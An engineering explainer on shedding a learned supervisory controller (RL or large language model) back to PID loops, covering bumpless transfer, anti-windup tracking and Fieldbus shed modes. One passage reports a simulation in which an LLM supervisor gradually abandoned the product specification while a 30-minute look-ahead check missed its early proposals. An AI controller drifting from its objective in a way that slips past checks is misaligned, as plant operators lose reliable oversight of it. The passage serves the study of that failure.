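# Handing control back from a learned supervisory controller to conventional plant control

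## The two control layers and what changes when one hands over to the other

Industrial plants and large buildings use layers of automatic control. In the bottom layer, dozens or hundreds of simple feedback loops each hold one temperature, pressure, flow or level at a target value. A slower controller above them often sets those targets. For a long time, a human operator or an optimizer with an explicit model of the plant did this job, but engineers have recently started to use machine-learning systems for it. When such a system fails, loses its connection or produces implausible targets, the simple loops have to keep running without it, and the handover should not disturb the plant.

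The simple loops and some fixed rules make up the base layer, which usually runs in a distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers and operator screens. A supervisory controller sits on top and writes target values to the base layer, typically every one to fifteen minutes. It counts as a learned controller if its decisions come from a model or policy trained on data. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulates a recent version in which a large language model writes two purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes and the base layer moves the valves.

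### One loop, and what it remembers

Most base-layer loops use PID control, short for proportional–integral–derivative. The controller compares a measurement with its target, the setpoint, and computes an actuator signal *u* from the error *e* (setpoint minus measurement):

$$u = b + K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

Here *b* is the bias, a fixed starting value, and *K* is the gain. *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>d</sub>* set the strength of the integral and derivative terms. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, and process plants mostly leave it out.

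Suppose a steam valve heats a water tank in a 20 °C room, and the setpoint is 60 °C. Each percent of valve opening raises the tank's steady temperature by one degree above room temperature, so holding 60 °C requires a 40% opening. If the controller has only a proportional term, with a gain of 5% per degree and a bias of 20%, the tank settles at 56.7 °C with the valve at 36.7%. The remaining error of 3.3 degrees keeps the valve open that far.

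In the 1920s operators corrected this offset by adjusting the bias by hand. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that instrument builders then automated the adjustment and called it "automatic reset". This became the integral term, which adds up the error over time and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. Once the tank settles at 60 °C, the proportional part is zero and the integral part supplies the missing 20 points of valve opening.

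The integral stores how far the valve has to open to hold this tank at this temperature under today's conditions. It is correct only if the loop has actually controlled the valve. If the controller keeps integrating while its output has no effect, the error never reaches zero and the integral grows without limit, which engineers call windup. The class notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* give the example of a heater with a setpoint of 120 °C and a maximum temperature of 100 °C.

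In a real plant, the temperature loop often sends a steam flow setpoint to a second loop, which moves the steam valve. If the steam pressure drops, the flow loop opens the valve further before the tank cools. This arrangement, in which one controller sets another's setpoint, is called a cascade. A supervisory controller basically adds another layer on top of the cascade.

Every loop also has a mode, which determines where its setpoint or output comes from. The simplest mode change is from manual to automatic. In one exercise in the same class notes, a person fixes a heater at 25% for the first 100 seconds, then a PI controller (PID without the derivative term) takes over. Under a learned controller, the mode is set so that the loop takes its setpoint from a remote computer.

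Shedding a supervisory controller means automatically removing it from control and dropping its loops to a lower mode. The fallback is whatever control and settings apply afterwards. For example, DeepMind and Google ran live trials of a learned controller for cooling commercial buildings with the building-controls company Trane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the learned agent recommends setpoints to the existing controllers, and that control returns to the building's existing sequence of operations when none of the agent's available actions is safe. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites. Because these were field experiments rather than a long-running deployment, they provide little evidence of how well such a handback works over years.

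Physically, then, very little happens at a shed. Some loops start taking a number from a different place.

### Seconds below, minutes above

A flow loop corrects itself within seconds, while the supervisor writes new setpoints every few minutes. The supervisor is deliberately slower because it can assume the loops have reached their setpoints only if the lower layer settles before the next write. A loop that behaves like a first-order lag completes 98% of a setpoint change in four time constants. As a rule of thumb, each layer is four to ten times slower than the one beneath it.

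For example, a flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds has essentially settled 40 seconds after a new setpoint arrives. If the supervisor writes a setpoint every five minutes, the base layer runs the plant alone for the other four minutes and twenty seconds. The learned controller could crash just after a write, and nothing would look different until the next write was due.

A plant with sound control loops will not normally fail as soon as its supervisory controller stops running. Any damage therefore tends to appear later, after people have stopped monitoring the handover.

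### Two kinds of bump

The first kind is a jump in the actuator signal when control switches. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019), which covers an alternative to PID, lists three situations where it can occur: enabling a controller, switching between controllers, and changing a controller's parameters while it runs.

In the heated tank example, the supervisor might have been setting the valve position directly, at 40%, while the idle PID loop still holds an output of 15% from its last use. When the PID loop takes over, the valve drops 25 percentage points. Making the idle loop's output track the actual valve position prevents this drop, because the loop then starts from 40%.

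Most supervisors write setpoints instead, so the loop underneath keeps running and its integral is already right. A jump can still happen if the shed moves the setpoint in one step. If the controller's proportional term acts on the error, going from 60 °C to 55 °C with a gain of 5% per degree cuts the valve opening by the same 25 points at once. Some learned controllers don't write setpoints at all. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, as a tuner of the PID loops themselves. A shed then either leaves the loops with the gains the tuner last chose or changes those gains while the loops are running.

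The second kind of bump is slower and, for a supervisor that writes setpoints, probably more important. For example, suppose a buffer tank has room for 3 more cubic metres and an outflow of 10 cubic metres an hour. The learned controller has set the inflow to 12 to build up stock before a busy period, and would have brought it back to 10 in a later write. If it sheds before that write, the flow loop keeps holding 12. No valve moves at the handover, but the tank gains 2 cubic metres an hour and overflows after ninety minutes.

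The switch worked correctly, but the inflow setting of 12 was one step in a sequence and made sense only while something kept correcting it. A level loop in the base layer that took over the inflow would prevent the overflow, but someone must already have installed it. A fixed valve opening is less of a problem for the heated tank, because its temperature drifts to a new value and settles, while the level in a tank with more flowing in than out keeps rising.

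This is why a smooth actuator signal doesn't guarantee an undisturbed plant. The guidelines in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* assume that the controller changes in a steady state, with the measurement equal to the setpoint, though the paper notes that they can extend to transients. The flow loop on the buffer tank meets that condition exactly, even though the tank is filling. Both that paper and the class notes use "bumpless transfer" to mean that the control signal doesn't jump, which is a narrower meaning than a plant operator might assume. A bump, properly speaking, is any disturbance that the change of controller itself causes, in the actuator signal or later in the plant. A transfer is bumpless if it causes neither, or keeps both below a stated size.

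Some disturbance may be unavoidable during a handover. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) describes a two-stage switch between controllers in a fluid flow. In the first stage, a new controller takes over with its internal state carefully initialized, but the flow still goes through a moderate transient on its way to a new equilibrium. In the second, a simplified version of that controller, initialized from recent signals, takes over seamlessly, probably because it holds the flow at the same equilibrium. If two controllers would hold the plant at different operating points, the plant has to move from one to the other, and an engineer can only choose how fast it does so.

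### Falling back is not shutting down

If the buffer tank gets close to overflowing, a separate system should step in. *Separating process control and safety systems*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, uses nearly the same tank as an example. One level transmitter and one control valve on the fill line handle everyday control. To prevent an overflow, the plant adds a second transmitter, a separate logic unit and a separate valve that stops the inflow. These share nothing with the everyday equipment.

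*Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes process control from protection systems by operating limits. Process control works within the normal limits. Protection systems, meaning trips and emergency shutdown, detect when equipment goes beyond the safe limits and bring it to a safe state. They should be sufficiently independent of the control system, and a trip should not reset itself without good justification.

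A shed is entirely a control action. After a shed, the plant keeps producing, perhaps less efficiently, and the supervisor can return within the hour. A trip usually stops part of the plant, and restarting it takes work.

Counting the fallback as a safety feature would be a mistake. HSE says that nobody may claim a failure rate lower than 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years, for a control system outside the safety-related category. It also warns that failures of ordinary control can raise the demand rate on the protection system, and so the chance that protection fails when the plant depends on it. A fallback that regularly lets the plant drift into a trip raises the demand rate in this way. The shutdown system has to work whether or not the handback does, and a good handback should not trigger it.

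### What is different about a learned controller

Everything so far would apply to a conventional optimizer too. Three things get harder when the supervisor is a learned one.

The two layers differ first in memory. A PID loop's memory is one number with a plain meaning, and an engineer can overwrite it with the current valve position. Some learned controllers store much more. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes policies built on recurrent neural networks, which pass an internal state from one step to the next, and a polymerization controller whose inputs include past data to cope with delays in the process. After an hour in fallback, that stored history describes a plant that a different controller has been running, and an engineer can't reset a recurrent state by copying in the valve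 position.

Failures in a learned policy are also harder to recognize than a stuck valve or a dead sensor, which has a clear signature. Rosenthal writes that the evidence is in the policy's weights and can be audited only after the fact. In six of ten runs in his own simulations, the language model gradually abandoned the product specification, until a one-line change to its prompt fixed the problem. A rule-based check simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead before letting it through, but it caught only the later proposals because each early one was acceptable on its own.

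The handover also depends on where the plant is operating at the time. Engineers tune PID loops around the conditions they expect, but a learned controller is useful partly because it moves the plant to operating points that the base layer seldom reaches on its own. In Rosenthal's column, the PID gains were carefully tuned at one operating point and did not carry over when the feed rate changed by 20% in either direction. Yet the language model did best in off-nominal conditions. In the conditions that suited it most, its accumulated error in reaching new targets was at most about 36% of that of a conventional model-based controller. If this pattern is general, the base layer is least prepared at the operating points that justify having a supervisor. The evidence comes from one simulated column in a single-author preprint, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

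The same study also reports cases where the language model did worse. When the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances, its accumulated error was about ten times that of the model-based controller. In a smaller test at normal conditions, with the language model writing setpoints to ordinary PID loops, the column did worse under every disturbance than with the PID loops alone. Removing the supervisor in that test would have improved control, so fallback is not always the degraded state people tend to describe.

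### The order of the work

A handback involves more than the switch, and much of the work comes before it:

1. While the learned controller runs, keep the idle parts of the base layer matched to what the valves are actually doing.
2. Detect that something is wrong, whether that is silence, a bad measurement or an absurd command, and decide how long to wait before acting.
3. Switch while the base layer can still recover. On the buffer tank this means before the 3 cubic metres are gone, with enough time left to close a valve.
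4. Change the modes of the affected loops, and give them settings that the plant can live with for hours (an inflow of 10, not 12).
5. Tell the operator what has changed and which loops now need attention.
6. Return control to the learned controller once the cause is understood and its internal memory matches the plant again. This is re-engagement, and it can cause both kinds of bump in the other direction.
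7. Test the whole path before the learned controller first goes into service, and keep testing it afterwards, because a fallback that nobody has used for a year may no longer fit the plant.

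## Keeping the standby controller ready: tracking, anti-windup and bumpless transfer

When a learned controller takes over, only the loops it bypasses go idle. If it writes the steam flow setpoint in a cascade, for example, the flow loop keeps running but the temperature loop above it is idle. The temperature loop is now the standby controller, and its output must always be right because a shed could happen at any moment.

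### How an idle loop goes wrong

Suppose the temperature loop uses PI control with a gain *K* of 2 and an integral time *T<sub>i</sub>* of 10 minutes. Temperature and flow are both expressed as a percentage of their measuring range, so differences are in percentage points. The learned controller is sending a flow setpoint of 62% and holding the temperature 1.5 points below the loop's own setpoint, maybe to save steam.

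The textbook chapter *PID Control* has a short proof that integral action removes steady errors. With a constant error *e*<sub>0</sub>, the controller's output after time *t* would be

$$u = K\left(e_0 + \frac{e_0}{T_i}\,t\right)$$

The integral term keeps changing while there is an error, so the loop can settle only at zero error. This reasoning fails for an idle loop, because changing its output doesn't affect the error. In the example, the standby output climbs by 2 × 1.5 / 10 = 0.3 points a minute, or 18 points an hour. Starting from 62%, it reaches 100% in just over two hours. A shed would then raise the flow setpoint by 38 points at once, and the integral would begin to fall only after the temperature had overshot its setpoint.

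Freezing the idle loop prevents windup but leaves its output stale. If the loop last ran yesterday and stopped at 48%, a shed today drops the flow setpoint from 62% to 48%, which cools a process that was already below its setpoint.

### Setting the integral to the right value

A PI controller's output is *v* = *Ke* + *I*, where *I* is the stored integral. To take over without a jump, *v* has to equal *u<sub>a</sub>*, the value that the learned controller last applied. The integral that achieves this is

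$$I = u_a - Ke = 62 - 2 \times 1.5 = 59$$

The loop's output then starts at exactly 62% and rises by 0.3 points a minute while the 1.5-point error lasts. The same ramp was windup while the loop was idle, but it is ordinary control now that the output has an effect again.

Some commercial controllers do this automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID function that back-calculates the integral term while the loop is in manual, so that its output matches either the operator's setting or a "tieback" input carrying the value in use. If the loop has no integral term, the function adjusts the bias instead, and the bias keeps its last value once automatic control resumes. A proportional-only loop settles at a point that depends on its bias, so every handover can change where the loop settles.

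A preset also relies on a single reading. If noise makes the temperature look half a point too low at that instant, the integral comes out a full point too low. Back-calculation gets around this by adjusting the integral continuously:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K}{T_i}\,e + \frac{1}{T_t}\,(u_a - v)$$

The first term is normal integration. The second pulls the standby output towards the applied value, at a rate set by the tracking time constant *T<sub>t</sub>*. When the loop is active and its valve can move freely, *v* equals *u<sub>a</sub>* and the second term vanishes. If the valve hits a limit, *v* and *u<sub>a</sub>* differ, and the second term stops the windup. This is why textbooks tend to treat anti-windup and bumpless transfer as one problem. *Implementation*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the computer version, which adds *Kh/T<sub>i</sub>* times the error and *h/T<sub>t</sub>*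 times the mismatch to the integral at every sample, where *h* is the time between samples.

The tracking isn't perfect, because the two terms pull against each other. With a tracking time of 1 minute they balance when

$$v - u_a = Ke\,\frac{T_t}{T_i} = 2 \times 1.5 \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.3$$

The standby output is 62.3%, and a shed causes a bump of 0.3 percentage points. If tracking starts from the stale 48%, the standby output is back up to 62.2% after five minutes.

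The standby loop has to track the value that reached the flow loop after any limits were applied. If the learned controller outputs 70% and a limit cuts this to 62%, the standby loop has to track 62%.

### How closely should it track?

The documentation for 20-sim, a simulation package, credits the control theorist Karl Johan Åström with the rule of thumb that the tracking time should be between the derivative time and the integral time. It adds that some authors set the tracking time equal to the integral time. For the standby loop above, that choice would raise the offset from 0.3 points to 3, which is the entire proportional term.

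Some older hardware behaves this way because of how it is built. *PID Control* shows that a controller can produce its integral term by passing its own output through a lag with time constant *T<sub>i</sub>* and adding the result to *Ke*, and says that many manufacturers still use this layout. If the lag receives the applied value while the loop is idle, the integral settles at 62 and the standby output is 65%.

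For a routine shed, 0.3 points is clearly better than 3. But sheds often happen because the learned controller has done something wrong, and then the larger figure can be better. Suppose the learned controller has pushed the flow setpoint to 80% and the temperature is now 10 points too high. A loop with a perfect preset takes over at 80% and initially lowers the setpoint by only 2 points a minute. With a 1-minute tracking time, the loop takes over at 78%, and with a 10-minute tracking time it takes over at 60% once the tracking has settled.

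That 20-point drop is a bump, but it's also roughly what a competent operator would have done by hand. Tracking copies the last applied value whether or not it was reasonable. A short tracking time is therefore the right default only if something else deals with unreasonable commands before the standby loop copies them.

### Storing no integral at all

The incremental form, also called the velocity form, avoids the problem by computing only the change in output:

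$$\Delta u_k = K(e_k - e_{k-1}) + \frac{Kh}{T_i}\,e_k$$

The controller adds this to the value currently in force and keeps no separate integral that could wind up or go stale. In the example, with one sample a second and a steady error, the first step after a shed is 0.005 points, from 62% to 62.005%.

*Implementation* traces the idea to controllers built around electric motors. The motor performed the integration because it stays where it last stopped. Manufacturers kept the structure when the technology changed, partly for compatibility with older equipment and also because it makes windup protection and bumpless parameter changes easy.

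However, this form can lose small corrections to rounding. If the output is stored in steps of 0.1 points, that 0.005-point increment rounds to zero every second, and the loop never corrects the error unless the software keeps the remainders. The form also needs an integral term. With proportional action only, the increments add up to *K* times the change in error since the takeover, so the valve position at the takeover becomes the new bias, which is the same problem as in Rockwell's function.

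### Controllers with more than one stored number

A PI controller stores one number, so matching its output determines its entire internal state. A more complex controller could have many internal states that all produce an output of 62% at the switch but quite different outputs afterwards.

Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, work out what causes the trouble. They compare the real system with an ideal one in which the incoming controller had been connected all along. If Δξ is the difference between the two at the switching time *t<sub>s</sub>*, counting the states of both plant and controller, the disturbance after the switch is

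$$\xi_{tr}(t) = \Phi(t, t_s)\,\Delta\xi$$

where Φ describes how the closed loop evolves on its own. If Δξ is zero there is no transient, even if the actuator signal jumps. So for Yamé and Kinnaert a transfer can be bumpless with a jump in it, which is almost the reverse of the narrow textbook meaning.

Their remedy is to have all the controllers share one memory, a set of stable filters whose inputs are the error and the value actually applied to the plant. The controllers then differ only in the fixed gains they apply to the filter outputs. For a PI controller and a filter with time constant *T<sub>t</sub>*, this gives exactly the back-calculation equation above.

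The older conditioning technique, which Hanus and colleagues published in 1987, calculates the setpoint that would have made the idle controller produce the output the plant actually received. The controller then updates its memory with this "realizable" setpoint instead of the real one. For the PI loop, this amounts to back-calculation with *T<sub>t</sub>* = *T<sub>i</sub>*, which gives a standby output of 65%. Under this approach, the 3-point jump is the normal response to moving from the realizable setpoint back to the real one, not an error.

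Finding the realizable setpoint requires dividing by the controller's immediate response to a setpoint change, so the method fails when that response is zero. *Bumpless transfer for discrete-time switched systems* (Malloci, Hetel and colleagues, 2009) credits Turner and Walker with extending the method to a wider class of controllers.

By the end of the 1980s there were enough of these schemes that people began to unify them. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviews several ad hoc remedies, then gives a general procedure. In 1994, Kothare, Campo, Morari and Nett published a broader framework that describes linear anti-windup schemes by two constant matrices. One feeds the mismatch between applied and computed output into the controller's states, and the other feeds it into the output. Back-calculation is the case where the first matrix is the number 1/*T<sub>t</sub>*.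 Malloci and colleagues list this work and a 1998 paper by Edwards and Postlethwaite among the standard descriptions of bumpless transfer methods.

Slow-fast decomposition is probably the easiest of the general methods to apply. *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls* (Cheong and Safonov, 2008) splits each controller into a slow part and a fast part. At the switch, the fast part starts from zero and the slow part starts from whatever value keeps the total output continuous. The formula again gives 59 for the PI loop.

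One of the paper's simulations resembles a shed. A PID controller that can't stabilize the plant runs for two seconds before a suitable one takes over. The control signal changes smoothly with the reset, but without it the signal spikes and the plant output jumps. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit because, according to the paper, a real plant couldn't respond as fast as the simulated jump.

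### When nobody has an exact model

All of these methods assume that an engineer can write down the standby controller's equations, which may not be possible in an old plant. *Dynamic transfer among alternative controllers and its relation to antiwindup controller design* (Graebe and Ahlén, 1996) covers switching between an existing analog controller, known only approximately, and a new digital or adaptive one. Graebe and Ahlén wanted transfer in both directions, without access to either controller's internal states and without waiting for a steady state, so that the old controller could take over again immediately if the new one made the plant unstable. A trial of a learned controller today has much the same requirements.

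Yamé and Kinnaert treat the standby controller as if it were itself a plant. A second controller adjusts the standby controller's input until its output follows the value in use, and the same arrangement with the roles reversed handles switching in the other direction. The paper reports laboratory and industrial applications, more than most of this literature offers. Cheong and Safonov class the method among those that need an explicit plant model. This is a little puzzling, because the tracking loop runs around the controller, and Yamé and Kinnaert describe it without mentioning a plant model.

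Zheng, Başar and Bentsman (2009), in *Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty*, explain why a poorly known controller can go unnoticed for years. Feedback from the plant masks differences between the design and what is actually running while the controller is active. That feedback is absent when the controller is idle, so the differences show up as a bump at the next transfer. The causes they list include software errors, varying scan times in programmable controllers, undocumented clusters of old PID loops, and linear approximations of nonlinear controllers.

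They also point out that a steady-state transfer is bumpless only if the standby controller's input and output both match those of the active one. No design can match both if the two controllers have different steady-state gains, so most designs match only the output. The PI loop has a similar problem. Its output can be held at 62%, but the 1.5-point error remains, so the integral starts changing as soon as the loop takes over.

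To handle the uncertainty, Zheng and colleagues put two loops around the standby controller. The inner loop stabilizes it using an approximate model, and the outer loop integrates the remaining output mismatch until it disappears. They tested two ways of choosing the gains on a controller with three inputs and three outputs, aiming for convergence within 0.1 seconds. When they added modelling errors at 90% of what each design could tolerate, the simpler design overshot heavily and took about 0.2 seconds to converge. The response of the other design, based on H∞ synthesis, which designs for a stated amount of model error, hardly changed. A tenth of a second is irrelevant at the timescales of a process plant, but large swings in the standby output could matter if a shed happened during one.

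Zaccarian and Teel's L2 approach focuses on the plant rather than the controller. It compares the plant's actual output with the output it would have had if the incoming controller had always been connected. The squared difference, added up over all time, must be finite (L2 is the name for signals with this property). They attach a copy of the plant's dynamics to each controller to estimate how much of the current measurement is due to the other controller's actions, and correct for it. Yamé and Kinnaert warn that this might fail if the plant model is inaccurate, or if the plant needs different models in different operating ranges. Plants that need several models are quite likely to be the ones where somebody wanted a learned controller.

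### What each method needs, and whether a neural network provides it

The requirements below all concern the incoming controller, meaning the one about to take over.

| Method | Needed about the plant | Needed about the incoming controller | Could it be a neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-calculation | Nothing | A PI or PID equation | No, it has no integral to adjust |
| Incremental form | Nothing | An output that is a change, to add to the value in use | Yes, if it was trained to output changes |
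| Conditioning (Hanus) | Nothing | Exact linear equations with an immediate response to the setpoint | Not directly; someone would have to solve the network backwards |
| Two-matrix framework (Campo, Morari, Nett) | A model, to check stability | Exact linear equations | No |
| Common memory (Yamé and Kinnaert) | Nothing | Exact linear equations | No |
| Slow-fast split (Cheong and Safonov) | Nothing | Linear equations with at least as many slow states as outputs | No |
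| Two-way tracking (Graebe and Ahlén) | Disputed | An approximate model, no access to states | Perhaps, near one operating point |
| Two loops (Zheng and colleagues) | A steady state | An approximate linear model and a bound on its error | Only if a linear model fits it within that bound |
| L2 (Zaccarian and Teel) | An accurate linear model | Mainly its inputs and outputs | Possibly, if the plant model is good |

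This difficulty with neural networks does not arise at a shed, because the network is the outgoing controller and has to supply only the value it last applied. A PID loop can track a value of 62% equally well whether it came from a neural network, a conventional optimizer or a person. For a shed from a learned controller to ordinary PID loops, back-calculation or the incremental form is therefore enough, and most of the general theory is unnecessary.

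It becomes relevant if the base layer contains something more elaborate than PID, or when control returns to the learned controller and someone has to initialize its memory. Even then, the network isn't always the harder controller to know. Its weights are in a file and an engineer can run it offline as often as necessary, while the thirty-year-old PID cluster underneath may have no documentation. But the network lacks a linear structure that the formulas can use.

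Some networks compute each output from the current measurements alone, so they have no internal state to preset. For such memoryless controllers, Malloci and colleagues act after the switch. A temporary extra controller moves the control signal in a straight line from its old value to the one the new controller would give, while limiting the disturbance to the plant. They simulated this for a steel mill in Eisenhüttenstadt, where the steering controller changes each time the metal strip leaves a rolling stand. In the simulation, the strip's sideways displacement at the last stand fell from 40 mm to 8 mm.

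The calculation requires an accurately known linear model of the plant, measurements of every plant state and fixed linear gains in the new controller, so it can't be applied to a network without changes. A plain ramp from the old value to the new one would need none of these, but it would give no guarantee about the plant.

### A recent application: switching controllers on a wind turbine

A wind turbine's job depends on the wind. If there isn't enough wind to produce the power the grid operator has requested, the turbine should capture as much as it can. If there is more than enough, it should hold the requested power. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (Grapentin, Hans and Raisch, 2025) presents a separate controller for each job. Both adjust the blade pitch and the generator torque, and a rule switches between them according to whether the available power exceeds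 the request by a set margin.

Neither controller is learned, so every equation is available. At each switch, the software picks the starting state for which the incoming controller's inputs and outputs one sample (4 milliseconds) earlier would have been closest to the real ones. Generally no state matches all of them, so the software solves a least-squares problem. The solution has an exact formula and takes very little computation.

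The published criterion adds the squared mismatches in pitch angle, torque, rotational speed and electrical power without weighting them. Unless the signals are rescaled, a few kilowatts of mismatch would outweigh any error in the pitch angle. Anyone copying the method should first check how the signals are scaled.

Grapentin and colleagues tested the design on a detailed simulation of a 3.4-megawatt reference turbine. In one run the wind dropped, and control switched back and forth between the two controllers from 655 to 665 seconds before the power-maximizing one stayed active. Pitch and torque made no large jumps, and the power overshoot stayed small. The researchers also mapped the operating points at which both controllers guarantee stability and a transfer can take place, though this alone doesn't prove that repeated switching is stable.

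The paper reports no run of the same wind drop with the state reset switched off, so it's impossible to tell how much the reset contributed to the smoothness of the transfer. Its most impressive result, a power-tracking error of 3.46 kW against 29.21 kW for an adapted version of a standard open-source controller, comes from a separate high-wind run. That result measures how well the tracking controller works, which has little to do with the transfer.

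## How control systems pass a loop from one mode to another

In the wind turbine, one program can contain both controllers and set the memory of either one directly. Process plants usually run their controllers on separate devices, which different companies may have built. The learned controller might run on a server, the temperature loop in the DCS, and the flow loop in the valve's own electronics. These devices can transfer control smoothly only if they exchange values and status labels in an agreed order.

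Foundation Fieldbus, a digital network standard for plant instruments, is a well-documented example. The textbook page *FF Function Blocks* describes its control functions as software blocks that run inside ordinary field devices and exchange digital messages. These devices can keep controlling without a computer, according to National Instruments' *Foundation Fieldbus Overview* (2014), so they can serve as a base layer.

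In the steam cascade, the temperature block sends its output to the flow block's cascade input, CAS_IN. The learned controller writes its flow setpoint of 62% to a separate input on the same flow block, RCAS_IN. The flow block's mode determines which input the block uses.

### The modes, and the four fields that hold them

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (Man) | Not used | The operator |
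| Automatic (Auto) | A local value, usually from the operator | The PID calculation |
| Cascade (Cas) | Another block, through CAS_IN | The PID calculation |
| Remote cascade (RCas) | A computer, through RCAS_IN | The PID calculation |
| Remote output (ROut) | Not used | A computer, through ROUT_IN |

A learned controller needs remote cascade mode to write setpoints and remote output mode to write valve positions. Remote output provides less protection because, in an output block, it bypasses the setpoint limits and the limits on how fast the setpoint can change, according to National Instruments' *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*.

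Setpoint limits may not apply in remote cascade either. They cover values that an operator enters, and the "Obey SP Limits if Cas or RCas" option extends them to setpoints from a computer. The PID block in Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) doesn't support this option, but the configuration screen displays unsupported options exactly like supported ones, so a ticked box doesn't show that the limits are enforced. Confirming that requires writing an out-of-range setpoint and checking how the block responds.

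Each block has four mode fields. *Target* is the requested mode, and *actual* is the mode the block is running in. *Permitted* lists the modes that may be requested. *Normal* records the mode the loop should usually be in, but the block does not act on it. National Instruments' documents differ on who sets the last two fields. According to its parameter list, the plant's staff can write both, but according to the 2014 overview, the device manufacturer defines them.

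A block can also enter two modes that nobody can request. In local override, an interlock or a fault response has taken over the output. In initialization manual (IMan), the path below the block is broken, and the block's output copies the value in use below the break.

While the learned controller is writing the flow setpoint, the temperature block is in IMan. In Fieldbus, the flow block sends its current setpoint of 62% back through a link called BKCAL_OUT (back-calculation output), and the temperature block copies it so that the standby loop's output stays matched. An option sends the measured flow over this link instead of the setpoint. With that option on, if the valve is wide open and the flow has only reached 50%, the temperature loop would take over from 50% instead of 62%.

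### A shed, step by step

Suppose the learned controller's server crashes just after writing 62%.

1. At first nothing changes. RCAS_IN still holds 62% with a good status, and the flow loop keeps following it.
2. A timer in the device, SHED_RCAS, runs out because no new value has arrived. The status of RCAS_IN then turns bad, as Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* describes for one of its transmitters.
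3. The flow block changes its actual mode according to a setting called SHED_OPT. Assume here that the setting leads to cascade.
4. The block can't enter cascade until the temperature block has initialized, so the two blocks first exchange a short handshake. The temperature block's output is already at 62%, so the flow setpoint doesn't move.
5. The temperature block leaves IMan and starts controlling. The temperature is 1.5 points low, so the flow setpoint begins to rise from 62%.
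6. The flow block publishes the setpoint it is actually using on RCAS_OUT, the back-calculation signal for the computer. When the server restarts, the learned controller's software can read the current value there.

According to the troubleshooting table in *PID Function Block*, the block sheds if the computer fails to write a value with "good cascade" status within the shed time. This can happen even if the computer hasn't crashed. For example, a learned controller could write sensible setpoints every minute and still lose control of the loop because its interface software gives them the wrong status. A separate checking program can also shed the loop deliberately, without waiting for the timer, by marking the remote value as bad.

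If the flow measurement is bad, PID control is no longer possible and the block drops to manual. In Rosemount's block the drop is automatic, and an option determines whether the target mode also changes to manual. According to Yokogawa, the block drops only if an engineer has selected that same option.

Some supervisors only add a correction to the loop's output through a feedforward input, and losing one of these may not change the mode. The PID block in *Pr 5350* keeps using the last usable feedforward value when that input's status turns bad. When the status is good again, the block adjusts its integral term so that the output doesn't jump. This is probably the least disruptive way to lose a supervisor, since the loop's integral action can compensate for a leftover correction, but the mode display doesn't show the loss.

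### Which mode the loop drops to

Yokogawa lists eight shed options, made up of four destinations with two versions of each.

| Shed option | Actual mode after the shed |
|---|---|
| Normal shed | Cascade if permitted, otherwise automatic, otherwise manual |
| Shed to auto | Automatic, if permitted |
| Shed to manual | Manual |
| Shed to retained target | Cascade if the target field includes it, otherwise automatic |

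The "normal return" version leaves the target unchanged, so remote cascade is still the requested mode. The "no return" version changes the target to match the new mode.

The retained target exists because the target field can hold several modes at once. Suppose the operators distrust the temperature sensor, so they had the flow loop in automatic before giving it to the learned controller. If cascade is still on the permitted list, a normal shed hands the flow loop to the temperature loop they were avoiding. A shed to the retained target returns the flow loop to automatic if the target field holds only remote cascade and automatic.

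Yokogawa explains that a normal shed goes to the permitted mode with the "lowest priority". This means cascade, though most control engineers would take it to mean manual. According to Rockwell Automation's *Control Mode Priorities and Indications* (2002), control engineers traditionally rank cascade above automatic and automatic above manual, but Fieldbus reverses this order, with out of service at the top and remote output at the bottom.

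The table entry for Yokogawa's last option also looks like a misprint. This option sheds to the retained target with no return. When that target doesn't include cascade, the table shows the block going to automatic but its target changing to cascade. In every other no-return entry, the target and actual mode match. If this entry is correct, the loop would try to move into cascade on its own, so the option is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

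Automatic mode also needs a setpoint, and none of the eight options specifies one. In remote cascade the block copies RCAS_IN into its ordinary setpoint, so a drop to automatic should leave the flow loop holding 62%. However, Yokogawa says that after a similar drop from cascade to automatic, the loop continues with the "user-set setpoint". That term could mean 62% or the last value the operator entered, which may be weeks old.

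The troubleshooting table in *PID Function Block* shows a loop in remote output shedding to manual. The valve then stays where the computer left it, and no controller is holding the temperature.

### The same choices in a DCS

Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* covers the PID function in PlantPAx, the company's DCS. If the output fails, an engineer chooses the response for each part of the loop separately:

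- The output either holds its last value or goes to a preset one.
- The setpoint stays as it is, holds its last value, goes to a preset value or takes the last measured value.
- The loop mode either stays the same or changes to one of two options, labelled "Manual" and "Auto/Manual".

Another setting latches all of these actions until someone resets them. Fieldbus uses one parameter to set both the mode a loop moves to and the rule for its return, while PlantPAx sets them separately and also lets an engineer preset the setpoint. The learned controller had left the inflow to the overflowing buffer tank at 12 cubic metres an hour, and a preset shed setpoint of 10 would have solved the problem. With the Fieldbus options alone, an engineer would have to program that change separately.

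These PlantPAx settings respond to a failed output or measurement, not to a computer that has stopped writing values. To use them for a learned controller, an engineer would probably have to make the loss of the supervisor trigger the same actions.

### Returning to remote cascade

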